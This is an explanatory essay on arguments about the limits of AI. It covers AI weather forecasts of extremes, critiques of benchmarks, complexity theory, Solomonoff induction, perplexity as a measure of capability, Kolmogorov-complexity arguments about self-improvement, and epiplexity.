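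*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead tested AI systems that produce a range of forecasts. Of the heat records over land in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI systems still gave better probabilities for extreme heat overall.

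Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of these temperatures may already have appeared in its training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. AI systems still beat the physics-based forecasts for heat and cold at almost every forecast range. Their advantage in wind forecasts shrank for the most extreme records.

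So these models still work somewhat beyond the local weather they learned from. But the test is limited, because a temperature that is new in London may be familiar in Madrid, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models can learn from similar events in other regions. They also cite studies in which AI models failed to forecast some unprecedented extremes.

### Simulating a brain

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that if the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate it. This reply relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that this computer would have to be a quantum one.

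Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that it assumes we already have the equations and the starting state, which for a brain means about 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events, so it would not predict an open environment.

The second answer is good, since nobody could measure a brain in that detail. The third sets too high a standard. A person is also one brain following one course of events, and a simulation that handled surprises as well as that person would be generally intelligent without predicting everything.

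Rapaport questions whether anyone needs to copy the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the way a system works, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Simulation is the goal for many AI researchers, and step 2 of the argument rules it out without good reason. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that the important question is whether the total number of serious accidents falls. He also notes that the specialists Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of complex systems reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

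Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without any preparation. A person can only use what their senses, memory and inherited nature provide. If that is enough for an adequate response, the necessary information is available and people don't need to predict the environment exactly. Engineers may still never find a way to build or train a machine that uses this information as well as people do.

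### The argument about benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that rising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are weak evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, when it first came out, although its problems are also harder.

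They make a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best one. Landgrebe and Smith explain these failures with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The criticism is fair. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but the OpenAI audit also found tests that reject correct answers, which make it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't show that the ability is absent, but they predict that tests built from new material will show that models can't cope with anything missing from their training data.

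The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts strongly against this prediction. Claude had no earlier proof to memorise, and Lean checks only the logic of a proof, so a persuasive style could not help. A mathematician guided the early work, but Claude did much of the rest. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is not a complex system in their sense, since Smith has long accepted that machine learning can outperform people in settings completely determined by fixed rules. The weather forecasts are better evidence about complex systems. Neither result covers the long conversations and changing social situations that matter most to their argument.

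### Avoiding hard problems

Another argument against powerful AI comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 trips, and every known exact method can take impractically long on large, difficult cases. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that improving intelligence is probably this kind of problem, so each further gain would take much more work than the last.

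The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results like these usually describe exact solutions in the worst case. Programs have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, a program had found a trip through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible trip. Mathematicians know this without knowing the shortest trip because solving an easier version of the problem gives a lower limit on the length of any trip.

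People can also change the problem. A self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for poor vision, and a warehouse can put markings on the floor so that its robots can always locate themselves. More computing power also helps, and a small advantage can have large effects. Branwen calculates that a 2016 chess program would score about 94% against the best human player, although both face the same enormous number of possible games.

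This is a convincing reply to the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI, but it doesn't show that every hard problem has a good approximation. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a trip through all the cities within a million times the shortest length, unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Distances on real roads are much more constrained, so this result doesn't apply to them.

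### Approximation in materials science

Materials science gives a less encouraging example. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines properties such as the colour of an LED. In theory, we can calculate the band gap by solving the Schrödinger equation. But the equation describes all the electrons together, so for 28 electrons and a grid with 10 points in each direction, just writing down the state takes 10^84 numbers.

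Physicists therefore use approximations. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for a fast method called LDA, and with the fourth power for a more accurate one called GW. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 1,000 electrons LDA would take about 17 hours and GW about two years. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, even the best version of GW got the band gap wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

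Researchers can discover such errors only by measuring the real material. They use calculations to narrow thousands of candidate materials down to a few, then make those in a laboratory. This works well if they can tolerate some failures. It is much less promising for a project that has to succeed at the first attempt, especially if it depends on several uncertain calculations in a row. Even with a perfect method, researchers could not calculate the band gap of a particular piece of silicon without knowing its impurities.

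AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a counterexample. Exact calculation is hopeless for proteins too, and earlier approximations were poor, but AlphaFold did far better by learning from known structures. Learning could improve approximations for band gaps in the same way.

AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory measurements of protein structures. It also compares related proteins from different species, so its predictions are less certain for artificial proteins with no natural relatives. Natural proteins may also be easier to predict than arbitrary chains of amino acids, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. AlphaFold shows that past experiments can replace many future ones when the new cases resemble the old.

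### Where approximation fails

Approximation is useless when an almost correct answer is worth no more than a wrong one. Modern encryption is designed to work this way. Someone who guesses 127 of the 128 bits of a key correctly still gets gibberish, and the gibberish doesn't reveal how close the guess was. Finding the key by trying 10^18 keys a second would take more than five trillion years on average. Attackers usually look for ways around the mathematics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as stealing keys and tampering with computers in the post. So strong encryption can stop an intelligent attacker from decrypting a message, but it doesn't protect the whole system around it.

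The details of chaotic systems also cannot be predicted far ahead. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately gives only about 20 more days of useful forecasts. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

A method that works on typical inputs can also fail if an opponent chooses the inputs. Quicksort is usually faster than merge sort. But on the worst possible list of a million items, a simple version of Quicksort needs about 10^12 steps instead of about 2 × 10^7. An attacker can send such lists to overload a computer.

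A low failure rate may not be enough for tasks where a single failure would be a catastrophe. The standard with ε and δ limits how often large errors happen, but not how much harm each one does. Testing is also slow, because being 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Landgrebe and Smith's demand for mathematical proof is more reasonable for such tasks, and engineers can sometimes meet it for a small, critical part of a system. People can't guarantee perfect judgement in these tasks either, so they rely on safety margins and backup systems, which can also protect against an AI system's mistakes.

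## How far does compression account for learning?

A model that predicts data well can also be used to describe them briefly. Some researchers conclude that learning is compression. If so, the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity would limit learning. The idea became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies compare their models by how well they compress text.

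### How a predictor compresses data

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It gives each possible message its own interval between 0 and 1, whose width equals the probability the predictor assigns to that message. It then stores the message as a binary fraction inside that interval.

Suppose messages use the symbols A, B and C, and the predictor always gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. We encode the message BAC as follows.

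1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 in those proportions. A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, and C gets the rest. The first symbol is B, so keep 0.5 to 0.75.
2. Divide that stretch in the same proportions. The second symbol is A, so keep the first half, 0.5 to 0.625.
3. Divide again. The third symbol is C, so keep the last quarter, 0.59375 to 0.625.
4. The binary fractions that begin 0.10011 fill exactly this stretch, so the five bits 10011 identify the message.

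The final stretch has width 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/32, and it takes log2 32 = 5 bits to pick out one stretch of that width. A symbol of probability p therefore takes −log2 p bits, which is one bit for A and two for B or C. When the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message. A receiver who knows the message's length can run the same predictor and reverse the steps. The predictor may also change its probabilities after every symbol, as a language model does.

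A predictor that assigns the wrong probabilities uses more bits than necessary. If the symbols occur with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the predictor above uses 1.5 bits per symbol on average, while one that swaps the probabilities of A and C uses 1.75. Lin's *GenAI from first principles* gives the general formula L = H + D, where L is the average number of bits per symbol, H is the entropy of the source, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the number of bits wasted by using the wrong distribution. No predictor can get below H, so training a language model to reduce L can only reduce D.

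A compressor can also serve as a predictor. To guess the next symbol, we add each candidate to the data in turn and see which version compresses best.

### Solomonoff induction

A predictor needs some starting probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal choice in the 1960s. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a universal computer as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), so

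M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, without counting extra bits that a program never reads. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. After a long run of 010101, most of the weight belongs to short programs that keep alternating, because every extra bit in a program halves its weight.

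If the data come from a distribution μ that some program can compute, Solomonoff induction has an error bound that depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest such program.

1. That program is one of those in the mixture, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), apart from a constant factor.
2. Taking logarithms, the code based on M is at most about K(μ) bits longer than the code based on μ itself, however long the data are.
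3. If a predictor's probability for the next bit is off by e, it wastes at least 2e² nats on that bit on average. So the expected total of e² over all predictions is at most K(μ) × ln 2 / 2.

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 347. On average, Solomonoff induction would therefore be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 34,700 predictions, even if the data went on forever. Unlike the generalisation bound for image classifiers, this bound doesn't require the data to be independent. The constant depends on the choice of programming language, as it does for K.

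No program can make these predictions. If one could, a second program could run it and always output the bit with the lower predicted probability. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor never gave the correct bit a probability above 1/2. But the error bound implies that Solomonoff induction must come close to certainty on every computable sequence. As with K, a search can keep improving its estimate of M(x), but no program can compute how close the estimate is.

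Marcus Hutter's AIXI, proposed in 2000, extends this method to choosing actions. It considers every program that would have produced its past observations and rewards in response to its past actions, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way. AIXI is uncomputable because it contains Solomonoff induction. It also has problems as an agent that better prediction wouldn't fix.

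### Computable substitutes

Leonid Levin found in 1973 that a search through all programs becomes computable if it also counts running time. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives each k-bit program about 2^(−k) of the total time. If a k-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search finds a solution in about 2^k × t steps, plus the time for checking.

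Levin search takes about 12 days to find a 20-bit program that runs in a second, and about 40 trillion years to find a 100-bit program that runs in a billionth of a second. The search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is too large for the search to be practical for all but the shortest programs.

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, has the same difficulty. It considers only programs of up to l bits that use at most t steps per action, and needs about 2^l × t steps to choose each action. Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with one over a much smaller family of models, and sampled possible futures rather than examining them all. Their agent learned to play a simplified Pac-Man, but it was not universal.

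Neural networks are a third substitute. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated random programs, ran them with limits on time and memory, and trained networks to predict the output. The best possible predictor for such data is a limited version of Solomonoff induction, because a predictor minimises L in the formula L = H + D by matching the distribution that produced the data. Larger networks came closer to this ideal, and some of what they learned also helped them predict other kinds of sequence. Nothing guarantees how close a network will get, but it can make a prediction without searching through 2^k programs.

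### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in 2006 whether a short, computable program could predict as wide a range of sequences as Solomonoff induction. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He proved that a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

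The proof again uses a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every bit of the program's output wrong. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. A predictor much shorter than n bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity below n.

A predictor not much longer than n bits does exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have produced enough output, then follows one of those that match the data so far. The programs that stop producing output eventually drop out, and from some point on the predictions are right. But no general method can calculate h. Legg also showed that for large n, a given formal theory can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Such a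 proof would show that the predictor has high complexity, which is impossible by Chaitin's theorem.

Legg concluded that there is no elegant, computable theory of universal prediction. A simple theory of intelligence could still exist. First, Legg's theorem, like the one about hallucination, relies on sequences built to defeat the predictor, which a useful learner may never encounter. Second, the theorem applies to the predictor as it is when it starts on the sequence, after any training. The weights of a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold up to 16 trillion bits, most of them derived from training data, but the program that trains the model can be far shorter. The theorem therefore allows a simple learning algorithm, as long as the trained model is complex.

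### Learning in a world with limited computing time

Legg's theorem leaves open what a single algorithm can achieve if the world runs on limited computing time. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of T rounds. In each round, the learner receives an input, predicts its yes-or-no label, and then sees the correct label. The inputs can depend on each other in complicated ways, as today's weather depends on yesterday's.

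They make two main assumptions. First, some program generates the inputs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T. Second, the labels come from a function fixed in advance from a known class with a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules such as "yes if the temperature is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule labels a colder day "yes" and a warmer day "no".

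Under these assumptions, Voitovych and colleagues prove that a single algorithm makes mistakes on a share of rounds that approaches zero as T grows, without being given the program that generates the inputs. For a fixed VC dimension, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if it has a subroutine that finds a function in the class to fit any given set of labels. How fast the share of mistakes falls depends on the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the process, the length of the shortest program that generates it within the time limit.

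An example shows why complexity matters here. Suppose the threshold was picked at random and each input is the midpoint of the range where it could still lie. Each label is then an independent coin toss, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. But the process can choose these midpoints only if the threshold's digits are built into it. Its description therefore grows by about one bit per round, and the guarantee no longer rules out this error rate.

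The algorithm uses a simulator that mixes the outputs of all programs within a time limit, much like Solomonoff induction with a clock. The learner draws N complete histories from the simulator. If the VC dimension is d, and D is the divergence between the real process and the simulator, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most of the order of

d log T + dT/N + dD + DT/log(1 + N/T).

The last term falls very slowly as N increases. If D is 100, keeping this term below 10% of the rounds requires N/T to be about 2^1000, ignoring constants. Voitovych and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better using complete histories alone. The algorithm therefore shows what is learnable in the limit, but it is impractical for processes that take more than a few bits to describe.

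A simulator that can continue the inputs so far in a plausible way is much more useful than one that can only generate complete histories. With it, the learner makes at most on the order of √(dT(1 + D)) more mistakes than the best function in the class, even if the labels don't come from a function in the class. For a VC dimension d of 1, a divergence D of 100 and a million rounds T, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes, or 1% of rounds, again ignoring constants. With only complete histories, learning can be impossible when the labels come from outside the class, even if the VC dimension is 1. Language models are simulators of the more useful kind because they can continue a text from any point.

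If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, then no efficient simulator can continue the output of every polynomial-time process. For example, suppose each line of a file gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. A program can easily write such lines by choosing the primes first. But a simulator given only the product would have to factor it to continue the line, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

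The obstacle can disappear when a process has special structure. Voitovych and colleagues give an efficient method for linear systems, where each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus random noise. The method works even if the influence of early states takes very long to fade. So whether a learner with limited time succeeds depends on which processes the world contains, and the hardest ones are computable.

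### Do better compressors have more ability?

Researchers have also tested the link between compression and ability directly. Since 2006, Hutter has offered a prize for compressing an excerpt from Wikipedia. Each entry's size includes its decompression program. By late 2024, the record entry had compressed a one-gigabyte excerpt to about 11% of its original size.

In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and reduced the same excerpt to 8.3% of its size, without counting the model itself. Chinchilla's weights take about 140 gigabytes, so under the rules of Hutter's prize the result would have been about 140 times as large as the original file. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia. The results for images and sound are more informative, because the model had trained mainly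 on text and had to pick up patterns from the data it was compressing. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

The following year, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent compared 31 public language models and found that average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose almost in a straight line with the models' ability to compress new text. This strong correlation doesn't show that compression produces the abilities, because spending more on training usually improves both.

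The KoLMogorov Test, which Ori Yoran and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. The model has to write the shortest program it can that prints a given sequence of text, audio, DNA or artificial data. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, leading models of 2024, did poorly. Yoran and colleagues trained models that beat earlier methods on the artificial sequences, but little of the improvement carried over to real data. A model can therefore predict a sequence well without being able to write a short program for it. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

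### The dispute over perplexity

The 2024 comparison came before reasoning models, which companies train further by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. Whether compression still tracks ability now matters for AI policy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large amount of data. He proposes using perplexity to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards, under which companies would agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

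Pachocki published OpenAI's results on code that the models had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, uncertainty per token fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the third model.

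Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

If loss measured ability well, ability should have accelerated at the same time. However, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes combining many benchmark scores show no such acceleration. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress in this could have kept benchmark scores rising in the years when loss hardly moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure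 of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to later stages of training.

The break may also partly reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat, and that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

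Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve and a criticism of the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI.

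| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. But compression does seem to matter, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 improved substantially on both measures, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

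In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions. He predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and the perplexity of their underlying pretrained models. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half the progress came without any improvement in compression (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity led the companies to look for improvements elsewhere. Kaplan worries that they would turn to more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

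### What loss leaves out

Loss is hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data and models do better on text that resembles their training data. This is why Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmarks to compare models trained on different datasets. A company could also raise its loss on purpose. Ivanov imagines a highly capable model that has been altered so that it gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as the test text contains a Z, but it loses almost none of its ability.

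Even an accurate compression figure combines the entropy of the text with the model's avoidable errors, and nobody knows how much of it is entropy. On OpenAI's test code, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 79% of the avoidable loss if the code's entropy is 0.70, but only 39% if it is 0.40. Epiplexity, a newer measure, is instead meant to quantify the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract.

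Loss also measures only how well a model predicts each token of an existing text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce perplexity. Yet writing out those steps can let a model solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

Loss is an average over all tokens, but some tokens matter far more than others. If one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token there from 1% to 50%, its loss falls by (ln 50)/1,000, or about 0.004 nats per token. Slightly better predictions of variable names in code could lower the loss just as much.

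## Can a short program come to know more than it started with?

The algorithm that trains a language model can be far shorter than the finished model, because most of the model's information comes from its training data. A program that receives no data has only its own code to work with, so some people conclude that it could never make itself more intelligent.

The fact behind this worry is easy to prove. Suppose a program with a complexity of K bits writes an output and stops. A slightly longer program can rebuild the first one from its K-bit description and run it, so the complexity of the output exceeds K by at most a small constant. If the program never stops, we also have to say when to look at its memory, which takes about log2 t bits for step t. For 10^20 steps, that is about 67 bits. (This assumes that the computer has no source of truly random numbers.)

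### The complexity argument against self-improvement

Anton, who posts on Twitter as atroyn, used this fact to argue against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself. The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the information available.
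2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
4. To improve itself, a program would have to write a successor more complex than itself.
5. No program can do that, so self-improvement is impossible.

Step 5 is right that complexity can't grow by more than a small constant, and this limit also applies to later generations. The millionth successor can be described by the original program plus an instruction to run it until it has written that successor, which adds only about 20 bits.

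The mistake is in step 3. Suppose one program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred recorded positions. A program that uses a parabola is better, and it is also simpler, because it needs only the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a bad reasoner can be extremely complex, because a full description of it has to include all its mistakes.

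Anton may have meant to compare only the simplest programs at each level of accuracy. In that case, a better predictor is at least as complex as a worse one. But engineers are very unlikely to have found the simplest program that predicts as well as theirs, so their program could improve without becoming more complex.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. AlphaZero after one game of self-play and AlphaZero after 10^20 games have almost the same complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games to play. But the second is a far better player. Running the first version long enough would produce the second, but at a million games per second this would take about three million years.

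The same is true of mathematical proofs. If the Riemann hypothesis has a proof that Lean would accept, a short program that tries every possible proof in order would eventually find one. The first proof it finds would therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the search would take too long to be practical.

Finally, real AI systems take in data. Downloading a gigabyte of new text can raise a system's complexity by up to eight billion bits.

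Anton's argument is right that facts that don't follow from what a system already has must come from observation. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, an AI can't find it out by building a more intelligent successor. AlphaZero could work out good chess strategy from self-play because it follows from the rules, but it couldn't work out who won last year's world championship that way. An AI still has a lot of room to improve, since it won't have drawn most of the conclusions that follow from its knowledge or examined most of the data it could download.

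### Complexity and mathematical power

A related argument starts from the halting problem. A program that correctly decides halting for every program of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits. Otherwise, a short program could use it to find all the programs of up to n bits that halt, run them, and print a string that none of them prints. That string would have a complexity above n bits, but a shorter program would have printed it, which is a contradiction. A closed system can't increase its complexity, so it seems to need outside data to become better at mathematics.

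In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls this a non sequitur. High complexity is necessary for solving all these cases but not sufficient. Adding random bits raises a program's complexity as fast as possible but gives it no mathematical knowledge. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Outside data would help only if the environment happened to display correct answers to halting problems and the system was built to accept them.

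A system with low complexity can still be powerful. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates 10^44 competing organisms and prints the winner. The winner could be extremely intricate, but its complexity would be no higher than the program's. He also imagines a 400-bit program whose simulated universe produces a vast civilisation with its own scientists. Taken as a whole, this civilisation and everything it learns would have a complexity of about 400 bits. Yudkowsky expects that even this civilisation could not find the 100th Busy Beaver number.

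No real computer could simulate such a universe. So Kolmogorov complexity puts no useful limit on what a closed program can learn, but a program with realistic computing time might still learn very little.

### Three paradoxes about information

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of information that takes computing time into account. They begin with three statements that information theory seems to support but experience seems to contradict.

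1. Computation can't create information. Applying a fixed procedure to data never increases its Shannon entropy, and it raises Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the procedure plus a constant. But AlphaZero turned rules that fit in a few hundred bytes into a network with tens of millions of parameters, and language models improve when they train on synthetic data, which other programs have generated.
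2. The order of the data doesn't matter. The total entropy of X and Y is the same whether an observer sees X first or Y first. But language models predict English text better forwards than backwards.
3. A model can at best learn to match the process that produced its training data, because no model predicts the data better on average than that process does. But in Conway's Game of Life, a few rules about cells on a grid produce "gliders" and other moving shapes. An observer who can't simulate every step makes better predictions by learning how these shapes move and collide, which the rules don't mention.

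Finzi and colleagues argue that the contradictions disappear if the observer has limited computing time.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Their measure starts from a two-part description of some data X. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the second part encodes the actual data using those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the expected total length,

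|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over possible data. The two parts of the shortest description have separate names:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that the observer can extract.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)], is what still looks random to the observer.

The million alternating bits with a random 1% flipped have an epiplexity of a few hundred bits, which is what it takes to state the rule, and a time-bounded entropy of about 81,000 bits, which is what it takes to list the flips. A million fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of a million bits.

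A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure generators exist, such outputs have time-bounded entropy close to their full length but epiplexity close to a constant. The computation therefore makes the output look random without adding much that can be learned from it.

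Mathematics is the opposite case. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers all the theorems that the proof assistant Lean can check. A short program can generate them by checking every possible text, so their epiplexity is low given unlimited time. A learner with limited time does better with a longer program that stores useful lemmas and methods.

This example is informal, and the proven results about structure are much weaker than those about randomness. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits of data, their proof guarantees only about 40 bits of structure. Experiments provide the evidence that real data contain far more.

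### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks, because nobody can search through all the programs that run within a realistic time limit. They measure how much information the training process needs to produce a network. The size of the stored weights would greatly overstate how much the network has learned, since even an untrained network has many weights.

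The simpler method, prequential coding, takes the network's loss on each new piece of training data, subtracts the finished network's loss on the same piece, and adds up the differences. On a graph of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens. The area is half of 6 × 1,000,000, so the estimate is three million bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls almost at once.

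This method is only a rough guide, because it doesn't produce a program of the estimated length. A stricter method, requential coding, does produce one. It trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network, and encoding each step takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between their predictions. Anyone who has these bits can repeat the training and get exactly the same student. Requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the simpler method, which usually gives estimates several times larger but mostly ranks datasets in the same order.

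### What networks learn from simple rules

The cleanest experiment uses elementary cellular automata, the rows of 0s and 1s that Wolfram studies. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Each of the 256 rules takes only eight bits to specify, but three of them gave very different results.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
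|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

So a very short program can generate data from which a limited learner can learn a lot, but another program of the same length may generate only noise.

More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure a network needs. In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better. Its epiplexity rose with computing power, probably because the networks learned more about moving patterns and their collisions. Above a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself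 and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly.

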